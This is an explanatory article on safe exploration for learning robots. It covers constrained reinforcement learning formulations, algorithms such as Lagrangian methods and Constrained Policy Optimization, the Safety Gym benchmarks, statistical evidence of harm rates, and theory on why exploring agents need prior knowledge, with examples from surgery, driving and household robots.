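# Safe exploration for robots that learn in surgery, on the road and in the home

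## What it means for a robot to learn by exploring

Safe exploration is the branch of robotics and machine learning that studies how a robot can learn by trial and error without doing harm. It deals with embodied agents, which are AI systems that sense and act in the physical world through a body such as an arm, a car or a humanoid. Their trial and error is usually reinforcement learning, in which they try actions, receive a number (the reward) that scores the result, and come to favour actions that earn more reward. Chess programs have learned this way for years and can lose a million practice games without hurting anyone. But a robot arm learning to unload a dishwasher will drop some plates, and a car or surgical instrument can injure or kill someone while it learns.

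### The learning loop

A robot arm bolted to a table might have the task of picking up a mug and setting it on a shelf. The *state* of the arm and its surroundings at any moment includes the angles of the joints, the position of the mug and whether the gripper is touching anything. The robot's sensors capture only part of this state. Gao, Gautam and colleagues point out in *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning robots, that a camera image gives evidence of an object's shape but leaves its mass and friction uncertain.

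The *policy* is the rule by which the robot chooses an *action* from what it senses, such as moving the gripper two centimetres to the left. The arm moves, the state changes, and the robot receives a reward. In the simplest version, the reward is 1 if the mug ends up on the shelf and 0 otherwise. One full attempt is an *episode*, which ends when the mug is on the shelf or on the floor, or when time runs out. Someone or something then has to put the scene back as it was, a step called the *reset*.

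After a batch of episodes, a learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions that tended to come before a reward become more likely. The quantity it tries to raise is the expected return,

J = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E means the average over many episodes, and γ (the discount factor, between 0 and 1) makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a mug that reaches the shelf after 50 steps earns about 0.61 and one that takes 100 steps earns about 0.37, so the algorithm favours quick success. Nothing in that sum registers a scratched shelf or a pinched finger. Engineers can subtract points for such things, but many researchers prefer to record harm in a separate number, the cost, and to put a limit on it, which is the idea behind the constrained Markov decision process.

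Real systems use the same loop on a larger scale. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) set 16 two-armed robots to work on eight tasks, including restocking grocery shelves, brewing tea and packing shoes. The policy was a vision-language-action model, a large model that turns camera images and written instructions directly into robot movements, already trained on recorded robot data. The reward was 1 for a successful episode and 0 otherwise, even though making tea could take three to five minutes. A central computer pooled the episodes from all 16 robots and sent out an improved policy every 50 training steps. After four hours, or about 60 robot-hours, the average score was 0.95. On the long tasks it was 0.91, compared with 0.68 for a policy that had only imitated demonstrations.

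Physical practice differs most obviously from simulated practice in the reset, which restores the scene between attempts. A simulator does this instantly. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a project in which 96 robots pool their attempts, human operators restore the scene and mark each attempt as a success or a failure. Two-legged robots seldom learn in the real world, and Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, suspect that this is because they recover poorly from falls and so cannot easily begin the next attempt without help. Some harm is irreversible, meaning that no later action of the robot can repair it. A shattered mug is a minor example because it is easily replaced, while torn tissue or an injured pedestrian is much more serious.

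### Why the robot has to try actions that look worse

Suppose the arm can take the mug by the rim or by the handle. It has tried the rim ten times and succeeded six, and it has tried the handle once and dropped the mug. The rim looks better so far, so a robot that always takes the better-looking action will grip the rim forever, even if the handle would work nine times in ten. Only more attempts with the handle can correct the mistake. Those attempts are *exploration*, which means taking actions with uncertain results to learn from them.

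In an old method called ε-greedy, the robot takes a random action with some small probability ε and otherwise takes the action that looks best. If ε is 0.1 and an episode has 20 actions, about two of them will be random. More elaborate methods add a bonus to the reward for states the robot has rarely visited. This bonus is sensible for a video game character, but it is a problem for a physical robot because nobody has measured the dangers of those states.

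Copying people reduces a robot's need to explore but does not remove it. Gao and colleagues describe a system called HIL-SERL that starts with 20 to 30 human demonstrations and then learns by trial and error, with a person stepping in when necessary. Mean success was 49.7% for the version that only imitated and 100% for the version that also practiced. Part of the reason is that demonstrations cover only the situations the demonstrator got into, and a robot's small errors soon lead it into others. But the improvement required a robot with a half-trained policy to move real objects, and Gao and colleagues add that such practice still depends on human oversight and physical safeguards.

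### Safe learning, safe deployment and mapping

Safe exploration means exploring within stated safety limits throughout learning. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, strictly require every intermediate policy to respect the limits, including the clumsy early ones. The safety of the finished policy in use is a separate matter. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, call it safe execution, and others call it safe deployment.

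A robot can be safe during training or reliable afterwards without being both. A policy may become reliable only after knocking over ten thousand simulated mugs, which does no harm. An arm can also complete its training without breaking a safety limit, then fail in a kitchen with different mugs. The change need not be large. In *Physical Atari* (2026), which presents a cheap, durable robot for learning experiments, the experimenters moved a policy to a second body after six hours of learning and found that even very small differences between the two bodies could measurably affect performance.

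Exploration also has an older meaning in robotics, which is travelling through unknown terrain to map it. Tang and colleagues use the word this way when they describe robots that find their way around buildings with a map and a policy for choosing where to look next. Learning, in the sense that matters for safe exploration, changes the robot's policy, the rule by which it acts. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a flat on its first day is exploring in the older sense, but its policy may stay the same. Similarly, when a mug slips and a robot arm tightens its grip, new observations have changed the arm's next action but not its policy.

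### Where trial and error can take place

Robots can learn by trial and error in a simulator, on recorded data, on a test rig or closed track, under supervision in the real setting, or in everyday use. These arrangements differ in who or what a failed action could harm.

A robot exploring in a simulator can't cause physical harm. Many copies of it can also practise at once, faster than real time. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) lists safety, scale and efficiency among the advantages of simulation. The weakness is the sim-to-real gap, the difference between how a simulator and the physical world respond to the same action. For example, a grasp that holds a simulated mug may slip on a real one.

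Learning from recorded data involves no new actions either. The algorithm works through logs of what robots or people did earlier and estimates which choices led to reward. Waymo, the driverless-car company, combined imitation with reinforcement learning on data from more than 100,000 miles of real driving, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026). But logs contain only what has already been tried. If no recorded attempt got the mug onto the shelf, more recordings of failure may not show how to do it.

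On a test rig or a closed track, the robot's actions are real, but engineers have set up the site so that failures do little harm. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 100 training runs on three kinds of robot, all of which started with policies from simulation and kept learning on the hardware. The robot in *Physical Atari* can run for weeks without human intervention, partly because a built-in reflex responds to high current and keeps the learning program from damaging the machine.

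A robot can learn in the real setting with a person supervising it instead of a fence around it. Tang and colleagues describe a car that learned to follow a lane with a safety driver on board. It learned to maximise its progress before the driver intervened. In the study with 16 robots, operators could also take over, and the training data included their corrections along with the robots' own attempts.

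In everyday use, a robot would keep learning while working for an owner or a customer. *Learning from Fleet Experience* comes close to this by using the ordinary work of deployed robots as training data. With 96 robots, success at packaging phones rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. But operators still judged the outcomes and reset the scenes, so the setup was closer to a supervised workshop than to a home where a robot works unattended.

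Safe exploration matters on the rig, under supervision and in everyday use, because each trial in these settings moves something real. Yang and colleagues see no need for it when a robot learns in a virtual environment and then works with a fixed policy, because no real failure can happen during the learning, though the finished policy must still be safe. But this exemption has limits. Someone had to safely take the actions in the recorded logs. And a policy from a simulator needs safe exploration again if it continues to learn on hardware, since the robot will meet situations outside the region that its makers know to be safe.

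### How common each arrangement is

Most robots that learned their skills through reinforcement learning did their exploring in a simulator. Tang and colleagues focused on research with at least some success in the physical world and sorted it by how each project used simulation. The following is a count of their entries.

| Skill | Simulator only | Simulator, then real practice | No simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
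| Walking and flying | 36 | 3 | 2 |
| Navigation | 23 | 2 | 4 |
| Handling objects from a fixed base | 17 | 2 | 21 |
| Handling objects while moving | 15 | 2 | 2 |
| Interaction with people | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Several robots together | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| **All** | **105** | **10** | **32** |

Simulation alone accounts for 105 of 147 entries, or 71%. Its share of all research is surely higher, because the survey favours work that reached physical hardware. The exception is the arm at a fixed station, where 21 of 40 entries used no simulator, though some of these learned from recorded data rather than fresh trials. Contact between a gripper and an object is hard to model, and failures on a tabletop do fairly little harm.

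That count is two years old, and parts of the field have advanced since. Shahid, Fatima and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, reviewed 220 studies. Most of the evidence came from simulation, and they found no report of a robot carrying out a reinforcement-learning policy autonomously in a living human. Fewer than 3% of the applied studies used methods with explicit safety constraints, which is less surprising given how much of the work used simulated tissue. Training for driving takes millions of interactions and still relies heavily on simulation, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*. Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed around 100 papers that used the open-source driving simulator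 CARLA, and they list transfer to real roads among the persistent difficulties.

Real-world practice has grown in object handling. The fleets of 16 and 96 robots both date from 2026. *VLA-Precision* (2026) explains why researchers accept the expense and risk: simulated practice avoids both, but the sim-to-real gap still limits how reliably the results carry over. So a robot that explores with real actions in late 2026 is most likely an arm in a laboratory or workplace, with a person nearby.

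### Three settings and four questions

A surgical robot works inside a patient's body, on soft tissue that deforms under the instrument, usually with a surgeon in control. A self-driving car moves at speed among people who never agreed to take part in its training. A household robot handles other people's belongings in homes its makers have never seen, around adults and children who have not been trained to supervise a machine.

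The requirements for surgery, driving and housework differ in four ways. The first is what counts as harm, since a force that a saucepan can withstand may injure an organ. The second is what happens if the robot stops. Yang and colleagues assume in their mathematics that a robot cannot avoid danger by stopping just before it, which is about right for a car on a motorway but perhaps too strict for an arm above a kitchen table. The third is who is watching and whether that person could act in time. The fourth is where trial and error is allowed. A car company can close off a track and fill it with dummies, a surgical team can practise on artificial tissue, and a maker of household robots can build a mock kitchen, but each substitute leaves out a different part of the real setting.

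## What a safety constraint can require

Before a robot can explore within a safety limit, someone has to write the limit in a form that a learning algorithm can use, and "don't hurt the patient" is too vague. Researchers have mostly limited the average harm per episode, the harm at any single step, the probability of harm, or the chance that the robot enters a state it can't return from. These limits permit very different behavior, as three mishaps illustrate: a surgical robot cuts a blood vessel, a self-driving car pulls out and forces another driver to make an emergency stop, and a household robot breaks a cup.

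### A budget for average harm

The most widely used formulation, according to Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, is a budget for expected cost. This is the constrained Markov decision process. The robot receives a cost c at every step as well as a reward r, and the algorithm looks for the policy π that will

maximise J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

subject to J_C(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d,

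where d is the budget. A robot can have several costs, each with its own budget, so that broken cups don't use up the allowance for pinched fingers.

Suppose the cost is 1 for each collision and 0 otherwise, ignoring the discount factor γ for now. With a limit of d = 0.1, the robot may average one collision in every ten episodes, so it can have about 100 collisions over 1,000 episodes and still be within its limit. The average is the same whether those collisions happen in 100 different episodes or all in one.

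Discounting loosens the budget further. With γ at 0.99, a collision at step 100 counts as 0.37 of a collision, so if every collision happened that late, the same budget would permit about 270. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* that the best policy under a budget may be partly random. For example, if a shortcut always ends in a collision and the long way round never does, a robot with a budget of 0.1 gets the most reward by taking the shortcut on one trip in ten.

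Engineers could instead subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each collision. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of test environments, gives the example of a car that earns money for each trip. If the fare is high enough, the car earns more by driving recklessly, even after the penalties. With a budget, engineers choose an acceptable collision rate and the algorithm adjusts the penalty to reach it. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) found that learning can be sensitive to the size of a fixed penalty. They rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle, part of which lay outside its safe area. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the robot spent far too much time outside the safe area. With a coefficient of 5, it limited that time but never learned to earn any reward.

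### A limit at every step

A stricter rule sets a ceiling on the cost of each action:

c(s_t, a_t) ≤ d at every step t,

where s_t is the state and a_t the action. Careful behaviour earlier or later can't make up for one breach. Kushwaha and colleagues give the torque in a robot's joints as an example, because exceeding the limit even once can damage the hardware irreversibly. Limits on the force against tissue and on the distance to the car ahead have the same form. If costs can't be negative, an expected budget of exactly zero amounts to the same thing as a ban on any cost at any step. The two rules come apart as soon as the budget is positive.

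A constraint that checks only the present step can act too late to prevent a breach. A car at 100 km/h needs roughly 50 metres to stop. If it is 30 metres from a stopped lorry, it satisfies a rule that requires a ten-metre gap, but a second later it will break that rule whatever it does. The constraint therefore has to rule out states from which a breach is unavoidable, as well as the breach itself.

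Absolute safety is even harder to guarantee around other people. Tomilin and colleagues observe that unpredictable pedestrians and imperfect sensors can make perfect safety impossible for a car, whereas controlling a nuclear reactor leaves no margin for error.

### A limit with a stated probability

If nobody can rule out harm, engineers can cap its probability. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper behind Safety Gym, give the usual form, called a chance constraint:

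P(c₀ + c₁ + … + c_T ≥ C) ≤ δ.

A safety constraint can require a robot to keep the probability that an episode's total cost reaches a threshold C at or below δ. If C is one collision and δ is 0.001, each episode has at most a 0.1% chance of a collision, but 1,000 independent episodes at that maximum have a 63% chance of at least one. The constraint also makes no distinction between an episode with one collision and an episode with 50. A related constraint accounts for severity by limiting the average cost of the worst episodes, such as the worst 5%.

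Some guarantees instead use probability to account for the possibility that the robot's model of its surroundings is wrong. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) requires the robot to stay within its expected-cost budget in every training episode, and proves that its method does so with probability 1 − δ under stated assumptions, where δ covers that possibility. Even when the model is right, the budget limits only the average cost, so a budget of 0.1 collisions still permits collisions.

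### The ability to return

Someone learning to fly a model helicopter keeps it low enough at first that it would land safely if switched off. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, turned this habit into a constraint. They began by observing that most exploration methods assume *ergodicity*, meaning the robot can get from any state to any other. This assumption fails for a helicopter because it can't return to flight after a crash.

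In their formulation the robot starts from a home state s₀ and explores until someone recalls it at time T, when it is in state S_T. Its exploring policy is safe at level p if there is a return policy π_r such that

P(π_r brings the robot from S_T back to s₀) ≥ p.

The probability covers both chance events and the robot's uncertainty about how its surroundings work. Moldovan and Abbeel require a single return policy that works across the possibilities, not just a way back in each one. For example, a robot might go through a one-way door knowing only that one of two corridors leads home and the other has a pit. A way back certainly exists, but no single plan has better than an even chance of getting the robot home.

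"Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes" requires that a robot remain able to return to its starting point with a chosen probability, called the safety level. The paper proves that deciding whether any policy meets this requirement is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every large case. Its algorithm instead uses a stricter condition that a computer can check, which rules out some safe policies. The algorithm was tested on a simulated rover in a two-kilometre by one-kilometre area of Mars. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could enter a crater and be unable to leave. Without the constraint, the rover soon got stuck in a crater, having reduced its uncertainty about the terrain by 3,214 units. The reduction was 7,680 units with a 98% safety level and 35,975 with a 70% level. The constraint improved exploration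 because it made the rover less likely to get stuck where it could learn nothing more.

A robot needs a limit on unsafe moves as well as the ability to return. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) describes another simulated rover at the same Martian coordinates, this time with both requirements. Versions with only one of them failed. With only the safety limit, the rover soon had no safe path onward, and with only the return requirement, every state was classed as reachable, regardless of the danger of getting there.

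### Testing the constraints on the three mishaps

The table shows what each constraint would permit if the budget and the probability were both 0.01 per episode. An episode is one operation, one car journey or one dishwasher load.

| Constraint | Cut blood vessel | Forced emergency stop | Broken cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected budget | About 10 cuts in 1,000 operations | About 10 stops in 1,000 journeys | About 10 cups in 1,000 loads |
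| Limit at every step | No cuts | No stops, if the car could foresee them all | No broken cups |
| Stated probability | Cuts in about 10 operations, with no limit on how many in each | Stops on about 10 journeys | Breakages in about 10 loads, with no limit on how many in each |
| Ability to return | No cuts, but no planned incisions either | Any number | Almost no broken cups |

A limit on average harm is reasonable for a home robot that might break a cup, because the same household bears the loss each time, a new cup costs little, and a robot forbidden to risk any breakage might never learn to unload a dishwasher. An average is much harder to defend for a surgical robot that might damage a blood vessel, because a patient who is harmed gains nothing from the safety of 99 others. A limit at every step suits surgery better, if the surgical team knows what force or position is dangerous before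 the robot reaches it.

Whether a safety constraint covers the emergency stop depends mostly on how cost is defined. Nobody hit anything, so a cost that counts only collisions stays at zero. Engineers would have to count hard braking by other drivers, and the car would need sensors to detect it. Even then, another driver might brake for a reason unrelated to the car.

The return requirement is a poor guide to how serious these mishaps are. It permits the emergency stop, which could have injured someone, because traffic flows normally again within a minute, but it rules out breaking the cup, which hardly matters. And if the engineers define "home" only as the robot's position, the robot can break every cup in the kitchen and still meet the requirement by returning to its dock. Ray and colleagues object that the requirement excludes good irreversible actions along with bad ones. Most of what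 a surgeon does is irreversible, as is cooking an egg. The requirement is still useful for a robot that might strand itself, and Moldovan and Abbeel allow engineers to combine it with other constraints at different levels.

### Lagrangian methods

An algorithm that learns under a budget has to trade reward against cost somehow. Lagrangian methods do it by putting a price on cost and changing the price during training. The price is a number λ, the Lagrange multiplier, and the algorithm works with

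L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d).

For a fixed λ, this is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc. Training repeats four steps:

1. The robot runs its current policy for a batch of episodes.
2. The algorithm estimates the average cost J_C from that batch.
3. It improves the policy using the reward r − λc.
4. It replaces λ with λ + α(J_C − d), or with 0 if the result is negative. The constant α sets how fast the price moves.

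An invented example shows the weakness. Suppose the budget is 0.1 collisions per episode, α is 2, λ starts at 0 and each batch has 100 episodes. The first batch averages 0.5 collisions per episode, so λ rises to 0.8. The second averages 0.4, which raises λ to 1.4, and the third averages 0.2, which raises it to 1.6. The fourth averages exactly 0.1, so λ stays at 1.6. The final policy respects the limit, but the robot has had 120 collisions in 400 episodes, against a budget of 40, because λ rose only after the robot had exceeded the budget.

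Starting with a high multiplier, λ, doesn't solve this either. Achiam and colleagues tried a starting value of 1,000 on simple simulated robots, which kept them within the limit but could greatly reduce the reward. They add that λ would later fall, and the robot could then discover a new and dangerous behaviour faster than λ could rise again. Something like this happened to their four-legged robot when λ started at 0. It roughly kept to its limit until about the 350th round of training, when it learned to run and its constraint cost rose sharply.

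### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam and colleagues designed Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) to keep every policy during training within the safety limit or close to it. At each update, CPO recalculates how heavily to weigh the constraint against reward. It allows only small changes, keeping the new policy within a *trust region*, the set of policies close enough to the current one.

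The algorithm first collects episodes with the current policy. From these it estimates g, the direction of change that raises reward fastest, and b, the corresponding direction for cost. If Δθ is the change in the numbers inside the neural network, the update solves

maximise g·Δθ

subject to J_C(π) − d + b·Δθ ≤ 0 and ½ Δθᵀ H Δθ ≤ η.

The first condition requires the new policy's predicted cost to be within budget. The second keeps the policy inside the trust region. H measures how strongly each change in the network alters the robot's behaviour, and η sets the size of the region. If no policy in the region satisfies both conditions, CPO ignores reward for that round and takes a recovery step that only reduces cost. Finally, it checks the proposed change against its estimates and shortens the step if necessary. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) emphasises that all the estimates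 come from samples of the old policy. The robot therefore doesn't need to try a new policy to predict its cost.

That prediction can be wrong. The formula treats cost as if it changed in a straight line, and the new policy may take the robot into states that the old one rarely visited. The samples are also noisy: ten episodes with a collision out of 100 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 18%. Even without sampling noise, the proven worst case is

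J_C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2η) · γε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest change in expected cost, in any state, from letting the new policy choose the action there. With η = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the last term is about 1,400 times ε. If the new policy adds just 0.001 expected collisions in its worst state, the bound allows 1.4 collisions above a budget of 0.1. Actual breaches in the 2017 experiments were far smaller, and an added safety margin, based on a learned prediction of danger, removed most of them. A limit on each state instead of the whole episode doesn't remove the difficulty. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024), which aims to satisfy such limits with high probability, also needs a recovery step for rounds in which no nearby policy fits.

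### Safety Gym and its successors

By 2019 researchers were testing their methods on different tasks and judging them in different ways. Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym to give them a common test. Its three simulated robots are a point that slides and turns, a small car and a four-legged walker. Each must reach a goal, press the right button or push a box to a target while avoiding marked danger zones, fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. The layout changes every episode, so a robot can't memorise a safe route.

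An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and each step with an unsafe contact adds 1 to the episode's cost. Ray and colleagues limited the average cost per episode to 25, which permits unsafe contact in 2.5% of steps. The simpler robots trained for ten million steps, so one of them could have made 250,000 unsafe contacts in training without exceeding this limit. Ray and colleagues recommended reporting the average cost over the whole of training, the *cost rate*, alongside the final policy's reward and cost. They compared two unconstrained algorithms, PPO and TRPO, with Lagrangian versions of both and with CPO. The results below are averages over all 18 constrained environments, given as percentages of PPO's scores.

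| Method | Cost rate in training | Final excess over the budget | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CPO | 64.6% | 59.3% | 78.4% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 26.5% | 1.8% | 33.1% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 24.5% | 2.6% | 24.0% |

CPO, the method designed to hold the limit during training, broke it more than the Lagrangian methods did. Ray and colleagues attributed this to approximation errors on harder tasks, though they had also left out the safety margin from the 2017 version. In complying with the limit, the Lagrangian methods lost most of the reward, and on the walker PPO-Lagrangian earned none. Ray and colleagues also acknowledged a deeper limitation of standard methods that keep no memory of past experience: "they must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them".

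Safety Gymnasium succeeded Safety Gym in 2023 with more tasks. According to *SB-TRPO* (2025), the benchmark's costs include touching or displacing hazards, leaving a safe region and exceeding a speed limit. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) used it to test safety filters, which change a dangerous action before the robot takes it. The filters greatly reduced or eliminated breaches during training and at least matched the reward of constrained methods. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the benchmark's limits are expected-cost budgets, again with d = 25. A method built around danger at each step did well on many tasks, but in one car task a version with a fixed penalty either missed the budget or lost its reward. A good score therefore shows that a method can keep the average cost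 down, but not that it can prevent a single serious accident.

Tomilin and colleagues released CRAX in June 2026. It runs on graphics processors and simulates up to 180 times as many steps per second as Safety Gymnasium. Its speed allowed ten repetitions of each experiment, compared with three in the 2019 study. The extra runs matter because the uncertainty in a typical score was about 40% of the average with three repetitions and 22% with five. Across 24 combinations of eight tasks and three difficulty levels, PPO-Lagrangian finished within the budget in 96% of cases, compared with 12% for unconstrained PPO, but it had the highest reward among safe policies in only two. A method called P3O had the highest in eight and finished within budget in 71%. No method was best in every combination, and all did worse when the robot had to learn from camera images.

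CRAX also shows that a final score can leave out safety violations during training. In a task where a humanoid had to walk below a speed limit, Tomilin and colleagues tracked the costs of four constrained methods throughout training. All four ended within the budget, but three had exceeded it earlier, and P3O's average excess was larger than the budget itself. The fourth, FOCOPS, stayed within the budget but barely learned to walk. In two other tasks, pushing a block and circling a point, every method exceeded the budget noticeably, since the robot first had to learn what was dangerous. Wendl and colleagues avoid much of this by giving the robot a cautious policy to fall back on before it starts. They report better safety and reward than rival methods in Safety Gym, and successful tests on physical robots.

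### Checking whether a robot meets its limit

A simulator can count every unsafe step, but a robot that rarely causes harm in the real world may need a great many trials before its record means much. Suppose it completes n trials without harm. If its true rate of harm is q and the trials are independent, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the record at 95% confidence:

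q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

A robot that has loaded a dishwasher 300 times without breaking a cup could still break one in an average of one load in 100. A surgical robot that has completed 1,000 operations without cutting a vessel could still cut one in an average of three operations per 1,000. To support a claim of less than one harmful trial in a million, a robot would need three million trials without harm.

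The rule assumes that every trial has the same rate of harm. A robot that is still learning violates this assumption, because each update creates a new policy with its own rate: q₁ in the first trial, q₂ in the second, and so on. The probability of a clean record is then

(1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₙ) ≈ e^−(q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ).

A clean record limits the sum of these rates to about 3, and so their average to about 3/n, but it doesn't limit the next rate, qₙ₊₁. For example, a robot arm could carry cups slowly for 1,000 trials without breaking any, learn that moving faster brings more reward, and break every second cup from then on. The record of the 1,000 trials would still be accurate, but it would describe policies that the robot no longer uses.

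Engineers can apply the rule of three if they freeze the policy and test only that version. Frequent updates require many more trials because each new version must be tested separately. If a robot changes its policy after every 100 trials, engineers can conclude only that each version's harm rate is below 3%, even if no trial causes harm.

Discarding all the earlier evidence may be too strict. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) works out how much the record of one version of a self-driving car can count as evidence for the next. If an assessor is certain that the new version is at least as safe, every fatality-free mile counts for the new version too. With 99% confidence, a long enough record can still make new testing unnecessary. But that confidence has to come from something other than the miles driven. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021)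 expresses doubt that engineers can justify it for learned software, because they can't explain well enough what an update has changed.

Keeping the policy fixed doesn't remove uncertainty about its safety either. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) points out that a new city or a change of season also makes old evidence uncertain. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), an assessor who doubts whether successive miles are independent eventually becomes less confident, even as the failure-free miles accumulate.

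A trust region keeps each new policy close to the last one, but this doesn't guarantee that the new policy will stay within a safety limit. The four-legged robot that broke its limit when it learned to run was training with a trust region.

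## Why safe exploration needs prior knowledge

A robot arm that has carried 1,000 cups without breaking one has evidence about the speeds and grips it used. It has much weaker evidence, or none, about the ones it has never tried. The argument that someone must therefore give it knowledge in advance has four steps:

1. Trial and error can't reveal what an action does until the robot has tried that action or one like it.
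2. Some actions do irreversible harm.
3. To avoid those actions altogether, a robot needs something other than its own trials to rule them out, such as a rule, a person's advice or a known similarity to actions it has already tried.
4. The knowledge that rules them out in surgery differs from the knowledge that does so on the road or in a kitchen.

The first three steps are almost purely logical. The fourth is a factual claim that depends on the later evidence from surgery, driving and housework. One body of knowledge could conceivably serve all three settings, since the same person can operate on a patient, drive a car and do housework.

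*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) reduces the difficulty to the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent has two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing indicates which is which. The agent can only guess, and more computing power wouldn't help because the agent has no data to learn from.

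Real robots seldom start with no prior knowledge, but their first move raises the same difficulty. *A computationally lightweight safe learning algorithm* (2023) points out that without prior knowledge, nobody can be certain that the settings chosen for a first experiment are safe. *Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control* (2024) proves a related result: a single measurement can't guarantee safety if the controller has no model of how its system moves. Measurements over a very short interval can be enough, but only if the controller also has a mathematical description of the safe region.

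### Why a perfect learner eventually destroys itself

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied agents that are sure to become optimal in every computable environment, meaning any world whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. Such a world may have hidden states, change over time and never reset. An agent is *asymptotically optimal* if, in every one of these worlds,

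V*(hₜ) − V^π(hₜ) → 0 with probability 1,

where hₜ is everything the agent has done and observed before time t, V^π is the reward it can expect from then on under its policy π, and V* is the most that any policy could expect. Both values lie between 0 and 1.

Cohen and colleagues proved that such an agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1 if no course of action in its world brings near-maximal reward forever, a condition they call *No Heaven*. The agent may still receive the maximum reward repeatedly, as long as its long-run value doesn't approach 1. Without the No Heaven condition, an agent could reach a state with nothing better left to find and then safely stop exploring.

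The proof works by contradiction. Suppose a delivery robot has driven off a loading dock four times, survived, and will never do so again. A second world could be identical except that a fifth drive brings maximal reward forever. The robot can't tell the two worlds apart, because they differ only after a fifth drive, which it never makes. In the second world it misses the best reward forever, so it isn't optimal there, which contradicts the starting assumption. The same reasoning applies to every later drive, so the robot must keep driving off the dock for as long as the opportunity recurs. It must also keep trying every other plan that a program could describe. If each drive has a 1% chance of wrecking the robot beyond repair, its chance of surviving 460 drives is below 1%.

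The theorem covers any event, not only the agent's destruction. Each event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that the agent eventually stops getting recognisable opportunities to cause it with even a small fixed probability. Cohen and colleagues call an agent that can no longer destroy itself "incapacitated", because an autopilot would have to lose most of its abilities before it became unable to crash. The word is too strong for a fenced-in robot arm, which cannot hit a passer-by but can still do its job.

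Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids the problem by assuming ergodicity, which means that an agent can recover from every mistake and loses only time by trying everything. Cohen and colleagues compare this with assumptions about sensor noise. A method that assumes the wrong kind of noise often performs only slightly worse, but one that assumes ergodicity may fail catastrophically because it doesn't account for failures that can't be repaired.

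Asymptotic optimality is lenient in one respect, because it compares the agent only with what is still possible from its present state. A wrecked robot counts as optimal if no policy could earn more reward from that state. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) had already reached a similar conclusion, that an agent in a world with traps either gets caught in one or isn't asymptotically optimal. It also found that a stricter standard, which compares the agent's total reward with what was possible from the start, can't be met in general unless the agent can recover from its mistakes.

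### The objection that no robot faces every possible world

The theorem doesn't imply that any particular robot will wreck itself. The makers of a household robot can rule out a world in which the thousandth broken plate brings endless reward, and the theorem then no longer applies. The theorem also concerns an unlimited future and doesn't limit how late the disaster can come, so a robot with a working life of ten years might never reach it. And most owners would accept a robot that loads the dishwasher well enough, even if it never finds a slightly better way.

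But excluding environments requires prior knowledge. Cohen and colleagues limit their result to agents that can't rule out any computable environment in advance, so the objection and the theorem are compatible. The theorem doesn't apply to a robot whose makers have told it which environments to ignore, but the robot's safety then depends on their being right. If they exclude environments in which a dropped pan shatters a glass hob, the robot will be wrongly confident that the hob won't break. The theorem doesn't establish how much prior knowledge is enough, or whether engineers have to assemble it again for each setting.

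Another option is to change the robot's surroundings so that it can recover from most mistakes. Cohen and colleagues compare this with how parents try to keep a child's world nearly ergodic, so that the child might break an arm but not a neck. A test rig with soft objects protects a robot in the same way.

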